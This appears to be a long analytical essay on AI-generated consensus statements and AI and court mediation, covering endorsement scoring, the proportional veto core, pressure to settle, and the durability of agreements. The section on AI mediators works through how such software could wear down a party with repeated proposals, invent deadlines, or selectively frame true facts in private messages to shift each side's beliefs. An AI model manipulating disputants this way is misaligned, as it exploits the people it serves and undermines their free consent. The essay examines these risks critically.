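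A language model can write a concrete compromise when the two sides are not far apart. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write compromises between pairs of people who felt differently about the safety of public places. In their leading example, one person feels safe in a close-knit neighbourhood and another worries about drug use in a local park in the evening. The model proposed that pairs of volunteers host activities in the park after dark, such as group exercise or children's games. Neither person opposed anything the other wanted, so neither had to give up much to accept a specific proposal.

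The way Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the best compromises could still favour empty text in a harder case. A separate model scored how closely each compromise matched the feelings in each of the two views, and the researchers preferred compromises with nearly equal scores. A text that scores 0.2 on both views therefore ranks above one that scores 0.8 on one and 0.7 on the other, although the second matches both views much better. The problem may be rare in practice, because when 50 people rated a sample of the compromises, the method that repeatedly revised its text using these scores produced the most acceptable ones.

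Researchers could test this charge directly with Tessler and colleagues' procedure, which already produces several drafts for each group, a ranking of them, and the members' initial positions. Raters who had not seen the rankings could score each draft on whether it gives a definite answer to the question. Researchers could then check whether the winners were less definite than the losers, and whether the gap grew with the group's initial disagreement. If winners were as definite as losers even in the most divided groups, the charge would fail for this system.

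### What the proportional veto core adds

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, can help with one half of the problem, the sharp text that a majority imposes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes that a statement should count as common ground only if it belongs to the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core gives every group of participants power to block statements in proportion to the group's size.

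Suppose there are *n* participants. A coalition *T* can block a draft if there is a set of drafts *S* that every member of *T* prefers to it, and

share of all drafts that are in S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here |T| is the number of people in the coalition and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0, a coalition of 30% can block a draft if its members all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to that one. The core consists of the drafts that no coalition can block.

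To find such a draft, the organiser can collect a random sample of drafts, pick a participant at random, remove that person's least favourite draft, and repeat this with new random picks until one draft remains. The number of drafts needed rises roughly with 1/ε² but does not depend on the number of participants, so the procedure could work for a whole country.

The core prevents some bad results that a majority election allows. If an LLM writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the Schulze method used in the Habermas Machine picks it. The core excludes it because the minority prefers nearly all of the other statements to it.

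But the definition uses only rankings, so it puts no requirement on content. In the earlier example, three people want the music to end at 9 p.m. and two want midnight. Suppose the system has written ten drafts, of which three propose 9 p.m. and seven mention no time. The two are 40% of the group, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They prefer the seven drafts with no time, which are 70%, so they can block every 9 p.m. draft. The other three are 60% of the group, so to block a draft with no time they would need to prefer more than 40% of the drafts to it. The 9 p.m. drafts are only 30%, so only drafts with no time are left in the core.

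If the system had written five drafts of each kind, the result would be the opposite. The two people would prefer 50% of the drafts to a 9 p.m. draft, which is not enough to block it. The three would prefer 50% to a silent draft, which is enough, so every silent draft would be blocked. The same five people with the same opinions would therefore get an empty statement or a one-sided one depending on the mix of drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* acknowledges that the mix matters and that voters should find it broadly acceptable, and it suggests that an LLM's usual output might be neutral enough. If that output tends to be bland, the rule would treat blandness as the neutral position.

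An odd result in the paper's experiments bears on this question. For each trial, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini 100 written character profiles and had it write one statement from each person's perspective, then rank all 100 statements as each person would. They measured the smallest ε at which no coalition could block a given statement, so a lower ε means better common ground. The table gives the averages as percentages.

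| Topic | Schulze winner | AI text from the topic alone | AI text from 20 statements | AI text from 20 statements and rankings | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 6.09 |
| Electoral college | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| Healthcare | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Policing | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Environment | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
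| Trust in institutions | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

On five of the six topics, a text that the AI wrote knowing only the topic did better than one it wrote after reading 20 people's statements. A text can therefore come close to common ground by this measure without reflecting anything the participants said. When the AI also saw how the 20 people ranked the statements, its text did better than the topic-only text on every topic, so information about people's preferences helped.

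This is weak evidence about vagueness, because the researchers did not examine the texts' content and most of the differences are small. The voters were simulated, and an AI-written text may appeal more to voters played by an AI. When the researchers used only conservative voters, the topic-only text did worse than a random statement on abortion and the environment. Text that a model would rate as neutral can evidently take a position that some people notice.

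### When it makes sense to leave a point open

Many lawyers and diplomats would dispute that a vaguer text is a worse one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of this view in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He argued that people in a diverse society can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. For example, judges with opposing theories of free speech may all conclude that a law violates it, and they can write a decision that doesn't address those theories. This lets them show respect for each other's deepest commitments and avoid an unnecessary quarrel.

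Sunstein's main example, however, supports leaving out the reasons for a decision, not the decision itself. If the neighbours and the owner agree on 10.30 p.m., it doesn't matter that they care about sleep and he cares about trade. A statement that everyone wants "a fair balance between sleep and trade" gives a shared reason but leaves out the time. Sunstein also saw a use for agreements on abstract principles, such as a constitution's guarantee of equality, but courts and legislatures then spend decades working out what those principles require, and nobody does that for a group statement about a pub.

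Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that each side can read in its own way. In 1967 the UN Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 242, whose English text called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has read this as some of the territories, and Arab governments as all of them, a reading that the French text favours. The wording made a unanimous vote possible, so the resolution would have received a perfect endorsement score, even though governments were still arguing over its meaning half a century later.

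The 1998 Belfast Agreement on Northern Ireland is a more encouraging case. It committed the parties to use "any influence they may have" to disarm the paramilitary groups within two years, but left unclear what would happen if they failed. The British government suspended the new institutions in February 2000 because the IRA had not begun to disarm, and the IRA still had its weapons when the deadline passed that May. It finished disarming in 2005, and the peace largely held. The ambiguity gave the parties time to build some trust, and an independent commission was already in place to verify the disarmament.

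In contracts, vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" can simply be cheaper. Robert Scott and George Triantis argued in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) that a contract's drafters choose between paying to define a term now and paying to argue about it later. The vague term is the better choice if

chance of a dispute × cost of the dispute < cost of drafting a precise term

If a precise definition of "normal wear" in a lease would cost £400 in legal fees, and a vague term carries a 5% chance of a £3,000 dispute, the vague term is the sensible choice because its expected cost is £150. In a mediation, though, the parties are already in dispute over the point. If there is even a 50% chance that they will dispute it again, leaving it vague has an expected cost of £1,500. The argument from contracts therefore supports vague wording on side issues, but usually not on the issue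 that brought the parties to mediation.

Leaving a disputed point open is reasonable if the parties know they are doing so, someone or some procedure can settle it later, and the delay does not favour one side. The sentence about the pub that omits the disputed point fails the last condition, because the music goes on until midnight while everyone waits. The ambiguous sentence fails the first. An endorsement rating does not measure any of these conditions, so a high score could come from a wise postponement or from a misunderstanding.

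The harm from vagueness also depends on what the text is for. A group statement binds nobody, so its vagueness mostly harms the officials and voters who read it and think the group has settled something. A vague settlement can send the parties back to court, although researchers who followed mediated disputes found that clear agreements lasted no better than unclear ones.

### Whether a group needs to agree at all

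Both the charge and the defence assume that a group should end with one text that everyone accepts. Volpe rejects that assumption in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025). He thinks AI can be useful to deliberation, but he questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether it includes everyone's moral outlook, and what idea of rationality is built into it.

Zaghouani reports that these doubts come from Volpe's reading of Habermas, in which consensus is a precondition for discussion, not its goal. People presumably have to agree on some things before they can argue well, such as that everyone may speak and should give reasons, but they can still disagree about the answer.

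Endorsement rewards evasive text only when a system must produce a single statement that people on all sides will approve. Without that requirement, the system could write: "All five of us want sound panels and a calendar of events. Three of us want the music to end at 9 p.m. and two at midnight." That text is specific, and each of the five could endorse it as accurate.

Volpe's position is weaker when a group has to make a decision. The pub will open on Friday whether or not the neighbours have finished their discussion, and a precise account of their disagreement doesn't tell the owner when to switch off the speakers. His objection is stronger for citizens' assemblies, because a legislature or the voters decide afterwards and may learn more from an honest account of disagreement than from a consensus with little content.

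Revel and Pénigaud (2025) reach a similar view from political theory in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that a people has no single will for a machine to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of that will. In their view, AI summaries should therefore show both where people agree and the tensions they can't reconcile, and should guide the public's thinking without binding it.

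Zaghouani turns this into a design rule that every draft the system offers must include a "tension" line naming the unresolved value conflicts. He has not tested the rule, and it is unclear how participants would respond. They might welcome the honesty, or they might rank a draft lower for reminding them of their disagreement. In the second case, a system that selects drafts by endorsement would need to make the line compulsory.

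Endorsement of a draft with such a line would also be evidence of "meta-consensus", which *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) proposes as the target for evaluating deliberation. Meta-consensus is agreement about the disagreement itself, such as which values are at stake and which options are legitimate. If all five people at the pub endorsed the sentence about 9 p.m. and midnight, the organisers could not mistake that for agreement on when the music should end.

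## Whether agreement rates reward pressure

Pressure makes a deal harder to refuse, and an agreement rate counts a deal made under pressure the same as one that both sides freely chose. The rate rewards pressure only if pressing people produces more deals, and the evidence on that is mixed.

A lawsuit can settle when some figure leaves both sides better off than a trial, but the two sides often disagree about what a trial would bring. If the claimant puts her chance of winning an amount *D* at p_c, the defendant puts it at p_d, and a trial would cost them c_c and c_d, the range of possible deals runs from p_c × D − c_c up to p_d × D + c_d. Its width is

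(p_d − p_c) × D + c_c + c_d

If a claim is for £10,000, a trial would cost each side £1,000, and both put the claimant's chance of winning at 50%, any settlement between £4,000 and £6,000 suits both. If the claimant instead puts her chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 30%, she won't accept less than £6,000 and he won't pay more than £4,000, so no deal is possible.

A mediator who persuades both sides that they are overconfident widens the range of settlements they would both accept by changing their beliefs. Pressure mostly works by making refusal less attractive, whether through expense, exhaustion after five hours of talks, or fear of annoying a judge.

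### Where pressure begins

A court that penalises people for missing a mediation is pressing them to attend, whereas a mediator who won't let a party leave until she signs is pressing her to settle. The difference matters because someone who had to attend can still refuse every offer.

A rule that people must mediate in good faith can also press them to settle, though it appears to govern only entry into mediation. A party who attends and rejects every offer may have to convince a judge that he was sincere, and the easiest way to avoid that is to accept an offer.

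Offering mediation can also become pressure to enter it. HMCTS (2023), the courts service for England and Wales, evaluated a change that made mediation the default for online money claims unless a party opted out. Referrals rose only from 17% to 21%, so most people evidently had no trouble declining.

Costs penalties are a harder case. In 2002 the English Court of Appeal refused to award Railtrack its legal costs, even though it had won, because it had turned down mediation. Two years later, Lord Dyson held that courts could encourage mediation "in the strongest terms" but should not order unwilling parties to take part, in a judgment quoted in the Civil Justice Council's *Compulsory ADR* (2022). To a party who might have to pay thousands of pounds for refusing, such encouragement could feel much like an order.

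Persuasion becomes pressure gradually. A true warning about the cost of a trial is useful the first time, but if the mediator repeats it eight times in an afternoon, the repetitions mostly make it unpleasant to stay. One test is whether the mediator would be as quick to warn a party about to accept a bad offer.

People can conform without being threatened or given an argument. Suppose five heirs are dividing the value of a house, and four accept the proposed split. The fifth may sign because she doesn't want to hold up the others, or because their acceptance is some evidence that the split is reasonable. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments moved toward the majority more often than away from it, and they too may have done so for either reason.

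### A pilot that most parties tried to avoid

Some kinds of pressure may not raise the agreement rate. The Ministry of Justice's *Twisting arms* (2007), an evaluation by the legal scholar Hazel Genn and colleagues, suggests that courts do not get higher rates by pushing more people into mediation. The evaluation covered a quasi-compulsory pilot and a voluntary scheme, both at a county court in central London.

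The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Scheme to increase mediation* (2004) describes the pilot's design. The court automatically referred about 20 cases a week. It asked each side for £100 and for dates when they could not attend a three-hour meeting with a mediator. A party who objected had to give reasons. According to Litigation Letter's *Court mediation*, those who still declined could be liable for costs if their reasons did not satisfy a judge.

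The court referred 1,232 cases to mediation, and in about 80% of them at least one side objected. Lord Dyson's judgment, which came weeks after the pilot began, may have encouraged parties to object. Only 172 cases, or 14%, had reached mediation by the end of the evaluation. The settlement rate was 55% when neither side had objected and 48% when someone had objected and then agreed to attend. With so few mediations, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap.

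The settlement rate changed more in the voluntary scheme, falling from 62% in 1998 to below 40% in both 2000 and 2003. The civil procedure rules of 1999 required judges to encourage mediation and to consider the parties' conduct when awarding costs, and the Railtrack decision of 2002 made the risk of refusing mediation plain. Genn and colleagues think that people who attended only to avoid a penalty were less willing to settle, and the mediators they interviewed agreed. The Railtrack decision came too late to explain the low rate in 2000, but the new rules could explain it. A change in the kinds of cases might also have contributed.

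Agreement rates do not always reward pressure to mediate. Suppose 20 of every 100 parties volunteer for mediation and 60% of them settle, which makes 12 settlements. If the court then compels the other 80 to mediate and 30% of those settle, it gains 24 settlements, but its rate drops from 60% to 36%. An administrator whose budget depends on the rate would do better to leave reluctant parties alone, while one whose budget depends on the number of settlements would want to compel everyone. The targets that Chinese judges have faced are closer to the second kind.

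### Compulsory mediation in England since 2024

In *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* (2023), the Court of Appeal abandoned Lord Dyson's position and held that courts may order parties to try to settle out of court. Since 2024, parties to most money claims under £10,000 in England and Wales have had to attend a free one-hour appointment with a court mediator, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Small Claims* (2026). According to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministry of Justice to introduce mandated referral to mediation for civil claims*, a judge can strike out the case of someone who doesn't attend, or order them to pay costs.

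Almost all the pressure in the scheme is to enter mediation, and the parties face little official pressure to settle once they are on the telephone. Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan* reports that attendance alone meets the duty, that mediators do not tell the court whether anyone engaged properly, and that the two sides never speak to each other.

Between August 2024 and August 2025, courts referred 81,206 cases to mediation, according to another ministerial written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mediation* (2026). Mediators handled 56,268 of them and 19,536 settled, which is 35% of the mediated cases and 24% of those referred. The earlier voluntary service settled more than half of the claims it received.

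The compulsory scheme may settle more disputes than the voluntary service did, despite its lower rate. If the voluntary service had taken 21 of every 100 claims and settled 55% of them, it would have produced about 12 settlements, half as many as the compulsory scheme produces for every 100 claims it refers. It is unknown how many of those cases would have settled anyway. Before the scheme began, the government forecast that it would reduce hearings by between 15% and 55%, a range too wide to answer the question.

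Lawyers who use the service report little pressure to settle. Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), in *Compulsory small claims mediation update*, say that mediators now ask at the start whether a settlement is possible during the call and will end it quickly if not. About 25% of their firm's vehicle hire and damage cases settle on the call, even though nobody disputes liability. A mediator who ends a hopeless call is treating the parties well, but doing so lowers the agreement rate.

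Reluctance may not be the only reason for the low rate. The University of Strathclyde's *Mediation in Civil Cases* reports that settlement rates tend to be low for the first year or two wherever its clinic brings mediation to a new part of Scotland, and the English scheme is about as new. But at a seminar in Pretoria described in Mondaq's *Civil Law Update Seminar 2026* (2026), lawyers complained that some people treated compulsory mediation as a "tick-box" exercise.

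Some parties settle after a court orders them into mediation they opposed. Mondaq's *How To Prepare For Mediation As Counsel* cites DKH Retail's dispute with City Football Group, in which the court ordered mediation even though one side argued that the case needed a judge's ruling. The parties reported a settlement within weeks. One case can't show that the order caused the settlement, but it does show that a party can object to mediation and still be willing to settle.

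### Voluntary and court-ordered mediation compared

Comparisons with unmediated cases show more about the effect of compulsion than raw settlement rates do. *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, a meta-analysis from the Department of Justice Canada, combines the results of many studies. It expresses each result as an effect size, which is positive when the mediated cases did better than the comparison cases. The table gives the average effect sizes, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

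| Outcome | Voluntary | Ordered by a court |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 0.14 (10) | 0.08 (9) |
| Parties' sense of fairness | 0.14 (7) | 0.14 (3) |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.12 (8) | 0.09 (6) |
| Satisfaction with the process | 0.15 (6) | 0.13 (3) |

The figures are easiest to understand as correlations between having mediation and getting the result, the measure that the department's researchers had used in an earlier meta-analysis of restorative justice. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of mediated cases that did and did not settle, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for unmediated cases, the correlation is

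φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

If 57 of 100 mediated cases settle and 43 of 100 unmediated cases do, φ is 0.14. If 54 and 46 settle, φ is 0.08. So where about half of cases settle, voluntary mediation adds about 14 settlements per 100 cases and court-ordered mediation about eight. Where about 90% of cases settle anyway, the same effect sizes would mean gains of only about eight and five.

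Both settlement effects are statistically significant, but the gap between them is small and based on few comparisons, so chance could account for it. Volunteers may also have already been more willing to settle. That can't explain the whole benefit of mediation, because the average effect was 0.12 in the ten comparisons that assigned cases at random.

Compulsory mediation could still add more settlements overall. If 20 of every 100 parties would volunteer, voluntary mediation, which adds 14 settlements per 100 participants, would add about three, while compulsory mediation, which adds eight per 100, would add eight. The fairness and satisfaction ratings give little sign that parties ordered to mediate resented the process, but the only statistically significant effects are those of voluntary mediation on fairness and satisfaction with the outcome.

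American studies disagree on whether ordering parties to mediate lowers the settlement rate. In Wissler's 2004 review, the two small claims studies that compared volunteers with parties ordered to mediate by a court found no difference in settlement rates or in compliance with the agreement. RSI's *The Effects of Mandatory Mediation*, a summary of research in small claims and general civil courts, reports a lower settlement rate for mandated cases. Mandated parties felt no more pressure to settle than volunteers did, but fewer of them were satisfied or thought the process was fair, so low reported pressure does not guarantee that people feel well treated.

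### The case against mediators

Mediation sessions are confidential, which makes them harder to study than court orders, but critics worry more about the sessions. Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, made the most influential argument in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). She wrote about California, which required divorcing parents to mediate disputes over their children. In some counties, if the parents failed to agree, the mediator could recommend an outcome to the judge. A mother who rejected the mediator's suggestion therefore risked an unfavourable recommendation, a risk she would not face in a voluntary process.

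Grillo also described pressure without threats. Mediators discouraged anger and talk of past wrongs, so a woman with good reason to be angry could seem unreasonable. Grillo thought that women who had learned to put relationships first were especially likely to give way, and that those whose husbands had dominated or abused them were in most danger. Lawyers, who might have objected, were often absent.

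Nancy Welsh's *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2001) describes a slower change. Early supporters of mediation expected the parties to talk to each other, think of their own options and choose among them. As courts adopted mediation, lawyers took over much of the talking and many mediators began giving opinions on what a case was worth. Self-determination came to mean only the right to refuse the last offer. Genn later made a similar complaint about English mediation, calling it "just about settlement" (reported in Smith 2009, *Civil engineering*).

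Welsh proposed a three-day cooling-off period in which either party could withdraw from a mediated agreement. This would give people time to recover from a long session and make the agreement rate more informative by removing deals that someone quickly regretted. But a party could also use the three days to look for a better offer. Without such a period, someone who signed under pressure usually has to prove duress in court to get out of the agreement, even though the mediation was confidential.

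In *Using Dispute System Design Methods to Promote Good-Faith Participation in Court-Connected Mediation* (2002), Lande argues against punishing people who mediate in bad faith, because judges would struggle to define bad faith and proving it would weaken confidentiality. Lande also warns that the rules could encourage mediators to act improperly. A mediator who can accuse a party of bad faith can use that threat to pressure her when she refuses a settlement figure, even if he never carries it out.

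The rules respond to a real problem, though. Lande quotes a Toronto litigator who, with "no intention of ever resolving this", would use compulsory mediation to delay a case and make it as expensive as possible. In a survey of lawyers in a federal court programme in Missouri, 18% said that a party had not taken part in good faith, while 63% had seen no bad faith. The litigator's tactic puts pressure on a poorer opponent, but it lowers the agreement rate. If the opponent runs out of money and drops her claim, the mediation goes into the records as an impasse.

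### How many parties feel pressed

Surveys suggest that most parties to court mediation do not feel pressed by the mediator. In the divorce and family cases covered by Wissler's *Representation in Mediation* (2010), 6% of parties felt pressed to settle by the mediator, 13% by the other side and 6% by their own lawyer. Almost all (97%) thought the mediator was neutral, and 92% thought the process was very or somewhat fair. The programme could require people to attend, so compulsory attendance does not inevitably lead to pressure during mediation.

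Each case has two main parties, so if 6% of parties felt pressed by the mediator, at most about 12% of cases included someone who did. The pressure they felt could therefore have raised the settlement rate by at most about 12 percentage points. The true effect is probably much smaller, since some of those parties presumably refused to settle and others would have settled anyway.

This reasoning assumes that people notice pressure and report it. Grillo argues in part that they may not, because a mother who has accepted that good parents compromise will remember a concession as her own choice. Wissler offers some reassurance, since the parties rated the process as less fair than their lawyers did and so do not seem to have been easily pleased.

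The survey provides less evidence about the people Grillo worried about most. Parties in cases involving domestic violence could ask for an exemption, so few serious cases probably reached mediation. Of the parties who mediated, 29% reported physical violence during the marriage, mostly not recent, frequent or severe. These parties were no more likely than others to report pressure. Mediators were less likely to report using their domestic violence procedures when neither side had a lawyer present (74%) than when both did (88%), so they may have missed some abuse in cases without lawyers.

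Parties' own lawyers may pressure them to settle more than critics of mediation suggest. Wissler cites research showing that, among people who tried to overturn mediated settlements because of duress, far more blamed their lawyer than the mediator. Having a lawyer present made no difference to how many parties felt pressured.

In 2017 an American Bar Association task force reviewed studies of mediators' techniques. Pressing and directive behaviour raised settlement rates in some studies and lowered them in others, and could also harm the parties' relationship and their view of the mediation. Recommending a particular settlement tended to have a better effect on settlement rates but to harm the parties' view of the process to a similar degree. An agreement rate therefore rewards some forceful mediators, but pressing does not reliably raise it.

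### Pressure by an AI mediator

An AI mediator has no courtroom authority and cannot keep anyone in a room. It can, however, send another proposal at almost no cost. Adri may make up to 15 in seven days. Suppose that one side would accept every proposal, while the other has a 5% chance of giving in to each one simply because she is tired of the process. After three proposals, the chance that she has given in is 14%. After 15 it is

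1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

But later proposals may also be better, since each party can tell Adri in private why it rejected the last one. If she accepts the twelfth proposal because it finally includes the repairs she asked for, the repeated proposals have helped her. If she refuses $900 in the third round and accepts it in the twelfth without learning anything new, she has probably just worn down. The operator's log would show which happened, though not what she learned elsewhere.

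Reminders about time can inform a party or pressure her. Telling a tenant that her court hearing is in six weeks gives her a fact she needs. A countdown to a deadline that exists only because the operator chose it makes it harder for her to think the offer over or ask a lawyer. Simply Resolved's Molly, which urges parties who are close to make another bid, falls somewhere between the two. Adri's visible votes can also put pressure on a party, because if she learns that the other side has accepted, she may feel that she alone is prolonging the dispute.

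Selective framing in private messages would be the hardest pressure for the parties to detect. In the £10,000 claim above, the true chance of success is 50% and a deal is possible between £4,000 and £6,000. Using only true statements, the software could send the claimant just the weaknesses of her case, lowering her estimate to 35%, and send the defendant just the strengths, raising his to 65%. The range of possible deals would then run from £2,500 to £7,500, two and a half times as wide. She may gladly accept £2,800, although going to trial is worth £4,000 to her on average.

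Human mediators also stress each side's weaknesses in caucus, often with good reason, because parties tend to overrate their chances. With software, someone could at least compare the two sets of messages afterwards. Adri avoids much of the danger of exaggerating these weaknesses by giving no legal opinion. A system that estimates the chance of winning at trial, like the one described on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, could avoid it by giving both sides the same estimate. Suggesting trade-offs, as Hale and Gratch's AI mediator often did, carries less of this risk because it can widen the range of settlements both sides would accept by improving the deal.

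Research outside mediation gives some reason to worry that agreement rates reward pressure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), a language model got more people to follow its advice than paid human persuaders did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

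Neither experiment involved a dispute, and a landlord with $1,500 at stake may be harder to persuade than someone answering a quiz. The more basic weakness of mediation by text is that the software receives only what people type. A human mediator who meets each party alone may notice that one of them is frightened, but a chatbot cannot tell whether a woman negotiating from home is alone or has her husband beside her, telling her what to write.

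## Whether deals counted as successes last

A deal that breaks usually still counts toward the agreement rate, because the court or company that arranged it has already recorded it as a success. For example, a tenant who gave in to the twelfth proposal may later find that her landlord has stopped paying. Someone who signed under pressure from a relative may stop keeping the terms once she lives elsewhere.

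### What it means for a deal to last

Researchers usually measure three parts of durability separately: whether each side does what it promised (compliance), whether the same people have new disputes, and the state of their relationship. These often go together, but not always. A landlord can pay the agreed $900 on time and then refuse the tenant a reference. Two neighbours who signed a timetable for a shared driveway may ignore it because they now get on well enough to ask each other when they need the space, and a compliance survey would record that as a failure.

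An agreement rate is more informative when multiplied by the share of deals that the parties keep. If a service settles 80% of its disputes but half of those deals collapse, it produces 40 lasting deals per 100 disputes. If another service settles 60% and 80% of its deals hold, it produces 48.

Whether a broken deal is worse than no deal depends on what it leaves behind. Let K be the deal's value to one party if the other side keeps it, B its value if the other side breaks it, and R the value of refusing. Signing is the better choice when the chance *q* that the other side keeps the deal is high enough:

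q > (R − B) / (K − B)

Suppose a tenant could expect $600 from suing, after costs and the risk of losing. Her landlord offers $900 in three instalments if she drops the claim. If he pays once and stops, and it is then too late to sue, she ends up with $300, so she should sign only if he is more likely than not to pay in full. But if the deal lets her go straight back to court and collect most of the balance, a default might still leave her with $700. She should then sign even if she is sure he will default.

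### A follow-up of 73 community mediations

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, tested directly whether a successful session leads to a lasting deal. They studied 73 mediations from centres in New York State, located in Buffalo and Elmira according to Pruitt's *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation* (1995). In most cases one person, the complainant, had made a complaint against another, the respondent. Each case had one session of about 75 minutes. Observers recorded what happened, interviewed both people straight afterwards and telephoned them four to eight months later.

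The researchers measured short-term success by whether the parties reached agreement, how satisfied they were at the end and whether they had achieved their goals. People now score AI mediators on similar measures. None of the researchers' three measures correlated with long-term success, which they defined as compliance, better relations and no new problems. Clear and feasible terms did not predict long-term success either.

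The parties reached agreement in 63 of the 73 cases, or 86%. Months later, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents said the other side had complied. If those shares hold for all 63 agreements, complainants and respondents each thought the other side had complied in only about half of the 73 mediations. Although 76% reported no new problems, as many people called the relationship unpleasant as pleasant.

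What happened during the session predicted more. When the two people worked on solutions together (joint problem solving), complainants were more likely to say later that relations had improved. When respondents had felt that the mediation was fair and that all the problems had come out, complainants later gave better reports on all three parts of durability.

This second result is more convincing than most survey findings because one person gave the rating and the other reported the outcome, so a cheerful temperament or a wish to please the interviewer cannot by itself explain the link. Respondents are usually the ones who have to pay or change their behaviour, so feeling fairly treated would plausibly matter to whether they do. But a respondent who already meant to make peace might also have found the session fair, in which case his attitude, rather than the mediator's conduct, would explain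 both the rating and the outcome.

The negative findings don't rule out a modest link, because 73 cases are too few to detect one reliably. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.32. Suppose that 60% of the deals that satisfied people lasted, against 40% of the rest. That difference would matter, but the correlation would be only 0.2, and the study would miss it about six times in ten. The comparison between agreement and impasse is even weaker, because only ten cases ended without agreement.

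A second paper, *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, also covers 73 hearings at two New York centres. Joint problem solving raised the chance of short-term success as well, while hostile behaviour lowered it. If the same behaviour helps with both, short-term and long-term success are probably connected, but the connection could easily be small. If joint problem solving had a correlation of 0.4 with each, and nothing else connected them, the two kinds of success would have a correlation of 0.16. The Buffalo and Elmira results therefore show that a deal with a good exit score may not last, but they don't show that the score is worthless.

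### Why small claims defendants pay

McEwen and Maiman's *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (1984) gives the best-known evidence that mediated deals hold. It covered 403 contested claims of $800 or less from six Maine courts, some of which went to a mediator and others to a judge. The researchers interviewed the parties, usually four to eight weeks afterwards, and telephoned again six to 18 months after the case if the defendant had not yet paid in full. Defendants were almost twice as likely to meet all their obligations after mediation as after a judge's decision.

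McEwen and Maiman attribute the difference to consent. They argue that a defendant who could have refused, but agreed in front of a witness, feels a responsibility for the promise that a defendant under court order does not. They accept that mediators and stronger opponents put pressure on people, but think that even someone who gives in to an unfair settlement bears some responsibility for it. Greater legal force does not explain the difference, because a mediated settlement in Maine became a court judgment once the judge approved it.

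They also suggest testing whether consent is real by checking whether parties sometimes turn down tentative agreements. In Maine, about 35% of mediations ended without a deal. By this test, an agreement rate near 100% would be a warning sign, because refusals are evidence that the remaining deals were voluntary.

Neil Vidmar, who studied a small claims court in Ontario, offered the simpler explanation that a defendant who admits owing part of the money is more likely to settle and more likely to pay, whoever handles the case. McEwen and Maiman reanalysed some of his data together with their own in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome* and concluded that mediation mattered more than any feature of the case. Vidmar then analysed the Ontario data again in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*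 and concluded that admitted liability mattered more.

Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, tested whether the process or the type of case explained the differences between mediation and trial in four Boston-area courts. She credited the process for the differences she found, but she found almost no difference in compliance.

Wissler's later review of small claims research favours mediation more clearly. In eight studies it covers, parties fully complied with between 62% and 90% of mediated agreements, usually one to six months afterwards. Six of these studies also compared mediated cases with tried cases, and five of the six found better compliance after mediation. One of the five had assigned cases essentially at random, so admitted liability is unlikely to explain its result.

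That randomised study found no other advantage in durability. People who settled in mediation were no more likely than people who went to trial to think the dispute was over, and they reported as many later problems with the other side. The agreements may have lasted because they were easier to keep. Mediated agreements more often allowed payment in instalments, and in two of four studies they gave the plaintiff a smaller share of the claim than a judge did. A smaller settlement can still leave plaintiffs better off if more defendants pay it. If 40% of defendants pay a £600 judgment and the rest pay nothing, plaintiffs get £240 on average. If 75% pay a £400 settlement and the rest pay nothing, they get £300.

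These comparisons are with trials, but many disputes would otherwise have ended in a private deal. *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes* (Clarke, Valente and Mace, 1992) compared three North Carolina counties that mediated minor criminal complaints with three similar counties that did not, and found high compliance with both mediated and informal agreements. Crediting a mediator with durable deals therefore requires a comparison with what happens without mediation, as does crediting one with settlements.

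Researchers have collected far less evidence on durability than on settlement. The Department of Justice Canada's combined analysis of mediation studies included 20 estimates of mediation's effect on settlement, five on compliance and one on long-term satisfaction. The average effect on compliance, 0.16, was somewhat larger than the 0.11 for settlement. If about half of people comply overall, an effect of 0.16 means that 58 in every 100 comply after mediation, compared with 42 without it.

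### Divorce and custody over longer periods

Deals about children have to last longest, and some researchers have followed them for years. Meierding (1993), in *Does Mediation Work?*, surveyed couples who had used a private divorce mediation centre in Ventura, California. Almost 90% of the cases that reached agreement on every issue had no further court action, and satisfaction did not fade with time. But couples who choose private mediation and agree on everything may be the ones least likely to fight later. Deals can also be broken without anyone going back to court. For example, a parent who misses half of the agreed visits may face no lawsuit because the other parent can't afford one.

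The Denver Mediation Project had a better design. According to Resolution Systems Institute, researchers offered free mediation to a randomly chosen two-thirds of couples contesting custody or visits. About 15 months after the final order, 4% of the couples who had settled in mediation had asked a court to change the order, compared with 11% of those who tried mediation without settling, 14% of those who refused it and 15% of those who were never offered it.

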